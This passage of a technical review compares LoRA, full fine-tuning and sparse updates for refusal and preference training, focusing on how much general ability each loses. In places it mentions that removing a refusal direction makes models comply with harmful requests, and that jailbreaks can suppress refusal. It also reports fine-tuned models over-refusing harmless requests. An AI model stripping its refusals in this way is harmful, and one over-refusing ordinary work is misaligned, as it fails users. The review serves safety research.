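Xue and Mirzasoleiman link the rank-1 result to earlier studies of chat models, which found that a single direction in a model's activations controlled refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that this account fits reasoning models less well. Removing the direction made them comply with more harmful requests but also damaged their general abilities.

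The same study suggests another reason a rank-1 adapter could be enough. In DeepSeek's 8-billion Llama model, whether the model refused or complied with some prompts depended on the first sentence of its chain of thought. DirectRefusal gives the model a fixed first sentence that leads to a refusal, which is a very narrow behaviour. A model that has to weigh a user's likely purpose, or answer the safe part of a request and decline the rest, may need a larger update.

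The models may also have had the ability to refuse already. Qwen-32B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 17% of the BeaverTails requests before reasoning training and 60% afterwards. According to *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, reasoning training masks a model's safety mechanisms without removing them. LoRA adapters on a few layers made four reasoning models much safer without reducing their reasoning performance. Restoring a hidden behaviour probably takes less capacity than teaching a new one, as when small adapters brought out mathematical ability in Qwen models.

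### A model for which LoRA failed

LoRA did not give a good trade-off when Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried to preserve instruction following instead of reasoning in Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model. They attribute this to instruction following being a simpler ability, which would make it resemble the simulated base task with a stable rank of 1.2, for which no adapter rank worked.

The explanation is possible, but it assumes that instruction following has a low stable rank. That is far from obvious, since following instructions can mean translating a letter, summarising a report or keeping to a length limit, and these tasks may depend on many different features.

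The model in the failed case is also less than a quarter the size of the smallest reasoning model in the successful ones. Morris and colleagues found that smaller models needed more trainable parameters to learn mathematics, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model recovered less fully when David and colleagues compressed its damaged adapter. A small model may also have less room to keep refusal separate from its other abilities.

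Instruction following, the ability they tried to protect, was also closer to refusal than mathematics was. Harmful requests and harmless instructions are often worded similarly, while a competition problem resembles neither. A model that learns to refuse too broadly will therefore probably start refusing ordinary instructions before it refuses mathematics. If so, the overlap between refusal and instruction following would explain the failure without assuming that instruction following is simple.

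Training DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in the same way would help distinguish these explanations. If LoRA preserved its reasoning, small size alone could not explain the failure. Experiments on larger chat models complete the comparison.

### Refusal training in larger chat models

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in four chat models. The training data contained about 4,000 jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. Refusal training used safe answers to these prompts, and DPO used pairs of safe and harmful answers. Some full fine-tuning runs also included 12,000 general examples to protect other abilities, while the LoRA runs used only the safety data.

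| Model and training | Successful jailbreaks (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) | MMLU (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.05 | 7.65 | 70.43 | 71.2 |
| Refusal training, full | 0.05 | 6.64 | 67.22 | 60.4 |
| Refusal training, full with general data | 16.25 | 6.80 | 68.84 | 61.4 |
| Refusal training, LoRA | 7.80 | 7.64 | 69.47 | 70.2 |
| DPO, full | 15.95 | 7.64 | 69.98 | 66.4 |
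| DPO, LoRA | 29.40 | 7.71 | 70.20 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.30 | 7.43 | 54.48 | 45.8 |
| Refusal training, full | 0.05 | 6.06 | 9.34 | 32.6 |
| Refusal training, full with general data | 15.30 | 7.10 | 63.41 | 42.0 |
| Refusal training, LoRA | 0.45 | 7.31 | 53.49 | 45.6 |
| DPO, full | 6.45 | 7.37 | 11.83 | 45.8 |
| DPO, LoRA | 11.15 | 7.58 | 54.40 | 46.2 |

The jailbreaks come from WildJailbreak, one of three safety tests that Mou and colleagues used. MT-Bench measures conversation quality, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

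The clearest evidence for LoRA comes from the refusal training of Llama. LoRA and full fine-tuning both stopped more than 99% of the jailbreaks, but full fine-tuning lowered the MATH-500 score by 13 points, while LoRA barely lowered it. In Qwen, full fine-tuning on safety data alone stopped more jailbreaks than LoRA, so we can't tell from those two runs which method is better at equal safety. But LoRA did better than full fine-tuning with added general data on all three safety tests and all four tests of other abilities.

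The DPO results are much weaker evidence that restricting capacity reduces the alignment tax. LoRA preserved Qwen's math performance better than full fine-tuning did, but it also stopped far fewer jailbreaks. Stopping the full DPO run earlier might have produced the same balance between math performance and jailbreak resistance.

The largest losses in the table probably don't reflect lost knowledge. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25% right, yet the fully fine-tuned Llama models scored 9% and 12%. Mou and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it started with the right option. In the fully fine-tuned models' answers, they found frequent refusals of harmless requests, and in one example the DPO model ignored the required format. The DPO model also kept its original MATH-500 score, so fine-tuning had not weakened all its abilities.

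These results also weaken Xue and Mirzasoleiman's explanation of the failed case, because they show that instruction following is not always too simple for LoRA to protect. LoRA refusal training hardly changed the MT-Bench scores of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, although holding a conversation depends heavily on following instructions. Mistral-7B's score fell more, from 6.55 to 6.20, but full fine-tuning reduced it to 3.08. The training data and settings differed from those for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, so the comparison can't establish that model size caused the failure.

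Mou and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for LoRA and 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning, which is a fiftieth of the rate in the two studies of reasoning models. They warn that full fine-tuning at too high a rate causes catastrophic forgetting, so some of the safety tax in the reasoning models may come from the higher rate. The learning rate can't easily explain all of the tax, because full refusal training still lowered Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score by 11 points at 10⁻⁶.

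Rank had only a slight effect in these experiments. Very high ranks improved safety less, as in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's experiments, but very low ranks reduced the model's general performance more, which is the opposite of what the restriction hypothesis predicts. The best rank for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen chat model was 16.

In most layers, LoRA moved the weights further than full fine-tuning did, so it did not work by keeping the update small. It still changed the model's internal activations less on harmless prompts, which Mou and colleagues attribute to the direction of the update. They compared the eight strongest input directions of each update with those of the original weight matrix. The greatest similarity was usually below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning, on a scale where 0 means at right angles and 1 means identical.

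This is weaker evidence of separation than it appears, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions also usually have a similarity well below 0.1, and the eight strongest directions are a tiny part of what a large matrix responds to. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried to reduce the overlap. Penalizing it during training made no significant difference, and removing it afterwards modestly improved results on only some tests.

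Refusal also seems unusually easy to add. When Mou and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B on 4,000 examples of finance or code, the model lost more general performance than it did with the safety adapter.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) did measure refusals of harmless requests, in a smaller comparison. Its method finds a direction in the activations that triggers refusal, blocks that direction, and trains the model to refuse without it. Repeating this process keeps a jailbreak from disabling refusal by suppressing a single direction. The paper compares full fine-tuning with rank-128 LoRA, which trained about 5% of the parameters. The two differed by no more than about 0.6 points in resistance to jailbreaks and in general accuracy. Llama 3 8B answered 95.2% of harmless requests after full fine-tuning and 97.2% after LoRA, while Gemma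 2 9B answered 86.1% and 94.4%.

Coalson and Hong suggest that training fewer parameters may have limited the side effects. But the full fine-tuning figures match a simple average of two tests, one with 1,000 ordinary requests and the other with 50 harmless requests that sound dangerous. Each of those 50 requests therefore moves the average by one point, so two of them could account for Llama's improvement, though Gemma's is harder to dismiss. The learning rates also differed, at 3 × 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for LoRA.

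LoRA had little alignment tax left to remove, because full fine-tuning lowered Llama's average on six general tests only from 61.2% to 61.0% and its MT-Bench score from 6.4 to 6.1. Coalson and Hong trained on 4,700 harmless requests as well as harmful ones, with a KL penalty that kept the model's predictions close to the original's on its own earlier answers. Mou and colleagues also added general examples, but GPT-4 wrote the answers, and their fully fine-tuned Qwen model still lost 10 points in mathematics. Coalson and Hong may have missed a similar loss because they did not use a dedicated mathematics test such as MATH-500.

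## Low-rank preference and instruction tuning against full fine-tuning

Preference and instruction tuning are broader than training a model to refuse harmful requests. They change how it answers almost any request, so they may need larger updates and interfere with more of its older abilities. In experiments, models tuned with LoRA have usually kept more of those abilities than fully fine-tuned models, but they have often learned less too. Only some of the experiments show whether LoRA preserves more when both methods learn the same amount.

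### Tuning for a higher reward

Lin and colleagues compared their remedies on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. In each of ten rounds, they trained the model on the best of 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts. To test LoRA, weight penalties or imitation of the model's earlier outputs, they went back to the starting model and trained it on the answers collected during those rounds, so the training answers were the same for all these remedies.

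LoRA reduced both the tax and the reward. The rank it needed depended on which layers had adapters. Lin and colleagues tried ranks from 16 to 512 with adapters on the MLP layers alone, and only rank 512 reached a reasonable reward. When they also put adapters on the attention layers, rank 16 was enough, even though that setup had far fewer trainable parameters than the rank-512 one. The parameter count was a poor guide to how well the model could learn the new behaviour.

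Lin and colleagues' settings may have limited LoRA's training. They used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for both LoRA and full fine-tuning, whereas Mou and colleagues set LoRA's rate at ten times that of full fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues also kept α at 32, so LoRA multiplied its update by 2 at rank 16 but by only 0.06 at rank 512. Some LoRA models may have had a lower reward and a lower tax because training had changed them less, and full fine-tuning might have had the same result if it had also changed the model less.

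Model averaging, the remedy with the best trade-off in nearly all the comparisons, uses the formula

averaged weights = (1 − w)θ₀ + wθ

where θ₀ holds the weights before preference tuning, θ holds the weights after it, and w is any number from 0 to 1. Each value of w gives a different balance between reward and older abilities without further training.

Adding pretraining text to the alignment data, as Ouyang and colleagues had done, beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on translation and common-sense questions. Even with four times as much pretraining text as alignment data, the mixture covered only about 0.1% of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens. Lin and colleagues suspect that so small a sample underrepresented some abilities. In their PPO runs, a stronger KL penalty reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging again gave a better trade-off.

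They explain the success of averaging with a simple model of classification. Two classifiers each rely on n weak features, of which they share m, and each feature fails with probability p. The accuracy of one classifier rises with (1 − p)√n. If both do the same task, the accuracy of the averaged classifier rises with

(1 − p) n √(2 / (n + m))

With no shared features, this is √2 times the value for a single classifier, because a more varied set of features is less likely to fail all at once. Averaging changes nothing when the features are identical, and it doesn't help when the two tasks have no labels in common.

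A network's early layers compute general features, such as representations of words, that are useful for both old tasks and new behaviour. Lin and colleagues therefore expected averaging to help most in those layers. When they averaged only the first 8 of the 26 layers, the reward and the scores on older tasks both improved. This fits their theory that averaging combines useful features from two models, but it also fits the simpler explanation that training had overshot in the early layers and a smaller change there improved both.

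They then let w differ between blocks of layers, keeping its mean fixed and choosing the values that made high-reward answers most likely. Three blocks gave a better trade-off than a single w for the whole model. With six or nine blocks, the reward rose further but reading comprehension fell, and the trade-off was slightly worse than with three. In this small case, adding adjustable values beyond the three-block setting increased the tax, as the restriction hypothesis predicts. But each of these models came from a full fine-tuning run, so the experiment provides little evidence about restricting the training itself.

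### PPO with rank-8 adapters

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, used LoRA because full fine-tuning of LLaMA-7B with PPO took eight large GPUs and they had two. They started from a supervised model released by AlpacaFarm, an open platform for such experiments, and added rank-8 adapters to the attention layers, which made about 0.2% of the parameters trainable. They compared the results with AlpacaFarm's fully fine-tuned PPO model.

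Sun and colleagues had a pool of language models judge each model's answers to 805 instructions against those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. To measure factual accuracy, they asked each model for biographies of 183 people, broke each biography into single facts and calculated the share that were correct.

| Model | Win rate (%) | Factual accuracy (%) | Facts per biography | Tokens per biography |
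|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, before PPO | 37.0 | 39.7 | 19.3 | 121 |
| Full fine-tuning with KL penalty | 46.7 | 34.5 | 37.1 | 248 |
| LoRA with KL penalty | 47.5 | 39.4 | 26.7 | 171 |
| LoRA without KL penalty | 48.2 | 38.4 | 33.9 | 218 |

LoRA matched the win rate of full fine-tuning and lost almost no factual accuracy, while the fully fine-tuned model lost 5 points. Part of the difference may come from length, since a longer biography has to include more obscure facts. But length probably doesn't explain all of it, because the LoRA model without a KL penalty wrote biographies nearly as long as the fully fine-tuned model's and was still about 4 points more accurate.

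The two methods also differed in more than capacity. The LoRA runs lasted 100 steps, while AlpacaFarm's run was equivalent to 40, and AlpacaFarm selected its model by win rate without considering its biographies. Adapter scaling also affected the results. With α at 1 instead of 64, LoRA's win rate was about 6 points lower, a drop of more than half the gain from PPO.

Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA regularizes the model in place of the KL penalty, because freezing most of the weights already discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. Consistent with this, removing the penalty from LoRA training did not lower the win rate. But they lacked the resources to run full fine-tuning without the penalty. That setup might have done equally well, so the experiment did not isolate any regularizing effect of LoRA.

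Their measurements of KL divergence also count against a strong version of the idea. After 180 steps, the model's outputs had diverged about six times as far from the supervised model's without the penalty as with the standard penalty. So a rank-8 adapter on the attention layers alone could still change the outputs a great deal. Win rates were highest at a moderate divergence, between 0.05 and 0.12 per token, and fell when divergence was much higher.

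### Code, mathematics and general instructions

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, made a more careful comparison by searching for the best learning rate for each method. They trained Llama-2-7B to specialise in programming or mathematics, so most of their results concern forgetting in general rather than the alignment tax. For each subject they tried continued pretraining, which is next-token prediction on up to 20 billion tokens of code or mathematical web pages. They also tried instruction tuning on questions and answers, with 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics.

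They measured learning with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and with GSM8K. They measured older abilities by the average accuracy on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge, which test common sense and school science. The LoRA figures below are for rank 256, except those for instruction tuning on code, which are for rank 64.

| Training | New task, full (%) | New task, LoRA (%) | Older abilities, full (%) | Older abilities, LoRA (%) |
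|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Code, instruction tuning | 49.7 | 41.7 | 41.4 | 50.9 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

A method's scores on the new task and on older abilities can come from runs of different lengths, so a row doesn't always describe a single pair of models. Still, LoRA clearly preserved older abilities much better than full fine-tuning did in code, where it also learned less, but hardly better in mathematics.

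To see whether LoRA preserved more at an equal gain, Biderman and colleagues plotted every model by what it had learned and what it had forgotten. The answer differed between the four kinds of training:

- In instruction tuning on code, LoRA had the better trade-off. At rank 256 it reached 49.8% on HumanEval, the same as full fine-tuning, and forgot less. Ranks 16 and 64 did not reach that score.
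- In continued pretraining on code, LoRA seemed to forget less at any score it could reach, but it needed more data to get there and could not match full fine-tuning's best score.
- In continued pretraining on mathematics, the two methods had much the same trade-off at first. Full fine-tuning then went on to far higher scores without forgetting more.
- In instruction tuning on mathematics, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off. It reached 64.1% after two passes through the data, while LoRA peaked at 63.4% after eight.

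Biderman and colleagues found it hard to say whether LoRA and full fine-tuning offer fundamentally different trade-offs. LoRA's advantage may depend on how much the new data differ from what the model already knows. They suggested that mathematics problems in English are closer to the pretraining data than code is, which would explain why lower ranks were enough to learn mathematics and could also explain why there was less forgetting for LoRA to prevent.

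Their test closest to alignment used Tülu-v2-mix, a collection of conversations and varied tasks for training assistants. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on MT-Bench, GSM8K and MMLU, even at lower ranks, and after six passes through the data it also forgot less. Because the gains were equal, this is good evidence for LoRA. The advantage appeared in long runs, which fits Xue and Mirzasoleiman's linear model, where full fine-tuning learns the new task early and does most of its damage later.

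LoRA also did better than two milder restraints. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero during training, and attention dropout randomly switches off some of the connections between positions in the text. In instruction tuning on code, models trained with either one generally learned and forgot about as much as fully fine-tuned models, while LoRA at rank 256 learned as much and forgot less. When Biderman and colleagues sampled 50 solutions to each HumanEval problem, the LoRA model also produced more distinct solutions than the fully fine-tuned model, though fewer than the original model.

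"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" also examines the update that full fine-tuning made during continued pretraining on code. Capturing 90% of the update's variation took 10 to 100 times as many directions as a typical LoRA adapter has, even early in training, and the number grew as training went on. This high rank could be evidence that full fine-tuning changes more than it needs to, but it may only reflect many tiny, possibly harmless changes, since the paper also found that adding faint random noise to a weight matrix produces a similar spread of singular values. Some of the extra directions may even have been useful, because LoRA learned less code than full fine-tuning at every rank tested.

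These experiments also show that poorly chosen hyperparameters can skew a comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning. LoRA worked best at about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, and rank-256 adapters learned much better with α at 512 than at 32 or 256, whatever the learning rate. This makes it more likely that Lin and colleagues' settings limited how well their high-rank adapters learned.

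### Equal accuracy and intruder dimensions

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, RoBERTa forgot less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning on each of six classification tasks. A difference in learning can't explain this, because both methods reached about the same accuracy on the tasks. The paper measured forgetting by how much worse the model became at predicting words in a sample of its pretraining text.

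But LoRA lost this advantage under other settings. In rank-8 adapters trained on MNLI, higher learning rates caused more forgetting without a corresponding improvement in accuracy, and at the highest rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Adapters with α fixed at 8 also forgot more than those with α at twice the rank, although both reached the same accuracy. Models with the same rank and accuracy could therefore differ widely in how much they forgot.

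To find out why, the researchers compared the rank-one components of each weight matrix before and after training. The direction of a component is its singular vector. After full fine-tuning, the strongest components pointed almost exactly where they had before. After LoRA, some of the strongest components pointed in directions unlike any in the original matrix. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* calls these intruder dimensions. A singular vector y of the tuned matrix is an intruder dimension if

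max over i of cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

where x₁, x₂ and so on are all the singular vectors of the original matrix and ε is a threshold the researcher chooses.

A direction can differ from all the original ones even though those together span the whole space. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, for example, a vector with equal components along 4,096 orthogonal directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each of them.

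Intruder dimensions appeared in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to at least 256. They were absent from a rank-2,048 adapter for mathematics, which resembled full fine-tuning. This is probably because a low-rank adapter has to fit its whole effect into a few strong directions, while full fine-tuning can spread the effect over thousands of weak ones. Lowering the rank can therefore create a kind of change that full fine-tuning does not produce.

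In the RoBERTa runs on MNLI, the number of intruder dimensions correlated with forgetting at 0.97 and had no significant correlation with accuracy. In LLaMA2-7B, its correlation with forgetting was 0.59. To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, the researchers weakened the strongest one in each matrix of a finished model. Multiplying its strength by 0.3 in a rank-256 adapter for mathematics removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by 0.1%. Multiplying it by 0.7 in a RoBERTa model trained on QQP also removed a third of the forgetting and left accuracy unchanged.

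This is strong evidence that intruder dimensions did damage and that much of their strength was unnecessary, but weaker evidence that they were worse than the rest of the update. As a control, the researchers shrank an original component of similar strength, and forgetting increased. But the original model relied on that component, so weakening it should do harm. A better control would shrink the whole LoRA update by the same amount, since Lin and colleagues recovered older abilities by moving all the weights part of the way back toward their original values.

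The last experiment trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each LoRA adapter into the weights before starting the next task. Models trained with LoRA lost their earlier abilities faster than fully fine-tuned ones, and those with the lowest ranks, which had the most intruder dimensions, lost them fastest. In contrast, Marchetta and colleagues found that ResNet-18 forgot less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning over six sets of classes. They searched for the best learning rate for each method, which may explain some of the difference.

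The sequential result matters for alignment because developers often tune a model in several stages, for example on instructions, then preferences, then refusals. If they merge a new adapter at every stage, damage could build up that a test of one stage would miss. The result comes from a small classification model, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a modern assistant.

### Larger models and broader tests

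Nearly all of these experiments used models from 2023 or earlier and measured only a few abilities. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. The researchers trained them further on a mixture of general examples and legal or medical ones, then used 28 benchmarks to measure what the models can do, how they behave by default and how reliably they carry out instructions. Each result is reported as a percentage change from the original model's score.

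Few benchmarks could have shown how much some models changed. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge, and IFEval, which tests instruction following, but its multilingual performance fell by 16%. Biderman and colleagues relied on three English multiple-choice tests, so they could have missed a similar loss with either low-rank or full fine-tuning.

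The training objective made a large difference. Thede and colleagues compared instruction tuning with DPO using the same number of examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size. Scores fell by an average of 12.66% after instruction tuning and 2.71% after DPO. Neither method limited which weights could change, so capacity does not explain the nearly fivefold difference. A more likely cause is the DPO loss's built-in pull towards the original model.

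Results on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, suggest that learning less does not explain why DPO forgot less. In the main experiments, DPO improved five of the seven models more than instruction tuning did, with a fifth of the learning rate. Some of those improvements were tiny, though, and LegalBench covers only part of what the training data taught.

The 12.66% figure includes both loss of ability and changes in style, such as answer length and how often answers contain bullet points or tables. After legal instruction tuning, measured verbosity fell by 39% for Gemma and 36% for Llama, but by only 3% for Qwen. Knowledge and skills fell much less, by 11% for Gemma and 4% for Llama. Thede and colleagues point out that some users would welcome shorter answers.

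Some of the lost performance also came back quickly. Instruction tuning lowered Llama's instruction-following scores by 13.5%, and DPO afterwards reduced the drop to 1.7%. The models had probably kept much of the ability but stopped using it, as some fully fine-tuned models did after refusal training.

Thede and colleagues found no consistent link between a model's size and how much it forgot. The model's family mattered more, with Qwen models generally the most stable. Earlier studies found that larger models need fewer trainable parameters to learn a task, but evidently this doesn't mean they keep their older abilities better.

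They tested LoRA only in legal instruction tuning of the medium-sized models (8 to 14 billion parameters). With the learning rate fixed, a higher rank improved performance on legal tasks but increased forgetting. Merging the tuned model with the original produced a similar tradeoff, since giving the tuned model more weight improved legal performance but also increased forgetting. They concluded that neither method separates learning from forgetting.

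This doesn't quite settle whether LoRA is better than full fine-tuning, because LoRA was compared only with the finished full run, not with full runs that stopped earlier or used lower learning rates. LoRA's curve could slope the same way whether it lies beyond or behind the Pareto front of full fine-tuning.

In an appendix, Thede and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with adapters of rank 8, 16 and 32 at learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. At every rank, a higher learning rate improved legal performance and increased forgetting, much as a higher rank had done at a fixed learning rate. A developer who wants less forgetting could therefore lower either one. Changing the learning rate doesn't change the number of trainable parameters, so that number can't have caused the differences within each rank. Biderman and colleagues' LoRA models often did best at higher learning rates, between 5 × 10⁻⁵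 and 5 × 10⁻⁴, so some of Thede and colleagues' adapters may have learned much less than their rank allowed.

The merging results look less favourable than those of Lin and colleagues, but the two are compatible, because averaging also lowered reward somewhat in the earlier study. Thede and colleagues tried several merging methods on Llama-3.1-8B, including ones that keep only the largest changes or drop changes at random, and all of them reduced forgetting but lowered legal performance. Merging after instruction tuning and then applying DPO recovered some of the legal performance while keeping part of the reduction in forgetting.

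### How tight the useful restrictions were

In most of these experiments, LoRA reduces forgetting but also reduces learning. A few show a better trade-off. LoRA forgot less at equal performance in RoBERTa's classification tasks, in instruction tuning on code and in long training on Tülu-v2-mix. The PPO comparison by Sun and colleagues also suggests a better trade-off, but another group had trained the fully fine-tuned model. In the mathematics experiments, however, full fine-tuning did as well as LoRA or better, and in the reward experiments of Lin and colleagues, full fine-tuning followed by model averaging beat LoRA.

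The rank that gives a good trade-off depends heavily on what the model still has to learn, so no single rank is a safe setting for alignment in general. In instruction tuning on code, the better trade-off came at rank 256, because adapters of rank 16 and 64 could not learn enough. Rank 256 is not a tight restriction. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, it gives 2.1 million trainable parameters, an eighth of the full number and 256 times as many as the rank-1 adapters that were enough for refusal training. Sun and colleagues' rank-8 adapters were enough for preference tuning, but their model could already follow instructions.

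## Sparse updates and updates confined to chosen directions

If the number of trainable weights determines how much a model forgets, then training any two sets of weights of the same size should preserve older abilities about equally well. Researchers have tested this by choosing weights at random or with gradients, and by steering updates away from directions that older abilities depend on. Ordinary full fine-tuning also provides evidence, because it sometimes leaves most of a model's weights unchanged without any restriction.

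### Weights that reinforcement learning leaves alone

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models, whose developers had used full fine-tuning, before and after each stage of training. The paper counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001.

| Model | Training | Weights unchanged (%) |
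|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Math 7B | GRPO | 68.5 |
| Mistral 7B (Math-Shepherd) | PPO | 80.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | 86.0 |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2 |
| Eurus 7B | KTO, another form of preference tuning | 96.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning and preference tuning changed roughly the same share of the weights in almost every matrix, and the average rank of their updates was above 99% of the maximum. These updates are sparse but not low-rank, unlike a LoRA adapter's, which are dense and low-rank. Tasks don't necessarily need updates of such high rank, since rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in Thinking Machines' reinforcement learning experiments.

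The source of the training data explained the sparsity better than the algorithm did. When Mukherjee and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a Qwen model on its own correct answers, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. Only about 7% stayed the same when DPO used answers unlike those the model would write. Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO run lowered the unchanged share only from 69.8% to 68.8%. If a model already assigns high probability to its training answers, its weights probably need little adjustment to make those answers more likely.

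Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sparse updates may be why reinforcement learning preserves older abilities better than supervised fine-tuning. They didn't measure forgetting, so this is a conjecture.

### Retraining only the changed weights

They also tested whether training the changed weights alone was enough. After a full run, they marked every weight whose final value differed from its starting value. They then repeated the run from the starting model with the same data, settings and number of steps, but set the gradient of every unmarked weight to zero.

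With DPO, 94.0% of the weights ended at the same values in the masked run as in the full run. With PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps, 90.5% did. Much of the agreement with PRIME was guaranteed, because the full run had left more than three quarters of the weights unchanged and the masked run froze them. Among the weights that could move, only a little over half matched. All of them matched to within 0.0001, but that is ten times the tolerance Mukherjee and colleagues usually use.

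The masked models scored slightly higher than the full ones. With DPO, they averaged 41.9% over five tests, compared with 40.3% for the full models. With PRIME, they scored 72.2% on MATH500, compared with 69.8%, a difference of 12 problems out of 500. Differences this small could be due to chance.

This experiment only weakly supports imposing a mask. Finding the mask took a full fine-tuning run, and the mask then blocked only changes that had cancelled out or never happened in that run. If the masked and unmasked runs produce nearly the same model, they also produce nearly the same alignment tax.

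The particular set of weights may not be special either. Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance, so each also changed many weights that the other did not. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites Adewuyi and colleagues (2026) for an even stronger result, that random sparse subnetworks are enough for reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

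### Changes hidden by rounding

Some of the weights that appear unchanged may have moved during training. The training software keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, in which small steps add up, but developers usually store models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), rounding to bfloat16 erases changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a typical step moves a weight by roughly 0.000003, so the stored value would change only after about 26 steps in the same direction.

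*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compared the bfloat16 and 32-bit copies of the weights in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model under five forms of reinforcement learning. Each time the trainer passed on new weights, the update was very sparse in bfloat16 but only weakly sparse in 32 bits, so most of the sparsity came from rounding. These measurements cover the short intervals between updates, and small changes have more time to accumulate over a whole training run.

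Mukherjee and colleagues' fixed tolerance could also hide changes. They counted any change of less than 0.00001 as none, but bfloat16 can record changes that small in weights smaller than about 0.0026. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) avoided this problem with a test that adjusts to the size of each weight, and still found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The difference between the two kinds of training is therefore real in the stored models.

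The learning rate may account for much of the sparsity. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* identifies it as the main factor controlling sparsity, because larger steps push more weights past the rounding threshold. In its GRPO runs, learning rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ made training unstable, and supervised fine-tuning typically uses higher rates. Sparse updates can therefore result from small steps, which could reduce forgetting even if every weight changed. In later experiments, sparsity did not predict forgetting.

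Where the changes fall may matter more than how many weights change. *The Path Not Taken* argues that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards learns away from the principal directions of the weights, which are the strongest components of the pretrained matrices. If older abilities rely heavily on those components, avoiding them would offer some protection even if many weights change.

### Masks chosen in advance

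A developer who wants to save memory or deliberately limit changes has to choose a mask before training, and the simplest mask is a random one. Rios, Dognin and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Sparsity May Be All You Need*. Their method, SpaRTA, gives each weight in the model's main layers the same small chance of being trainable and freezes the rest. They compared it with LoRA on sentiment and language-understanding tasks.

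SpaRTA did better than rank-8 LoRA on five of seven tasks in Mistral-7B-Instruct and three of seven in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with about 0.05% of the weights trainable in each case. On film reviews, the Mistral model scored 97.4% with SpaRTA, 97.1% with LoRA and 97.3% with full fine-tuning. However, training only the final classification layer already gave 95.8%, so there was little left to learn on this task.

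Rios and colleagues conclude that the number of independent parameters matters more than how a method arranges them. They also found that nearly all the weight changes in the official instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B had full or almost full rank. This suggests that LoRA doesn't work by imitating a naturally low-rank update. But the experiments didn't measure forgetting.

Other methods choose the mask after fine-tuning the whole model once. They identify the weights that changed most, then restart from the original model and train only those weights. Mukherjee and colleagues cite lottery ticket adaptation, from 2024, among earlier methods that reduced forgetting by training a task-specific subnetwork. It is named after the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small subnetwork that can match the full network's performance when trained alone.

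Preference tuning can also update only a very small part of the model. In *ComPO*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained only the output layer, which turns a model's final activations into a score for each possible next token. They used pairs of answers that had similar probabilities under the starting model, because DPO can handle such pairs badly and even make the preferred answer less likely.

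ComPO makes 1,600 to 1,800 small random changes to the output layer and checks whether each one makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. It combines the results into a single direction to use in place of the usual gradient, sets the small entries to zero and moves the weights along what remains. This left about 1% of the output layer's weights to change, or roughly 0.02% of a 7-billion-parameter model.

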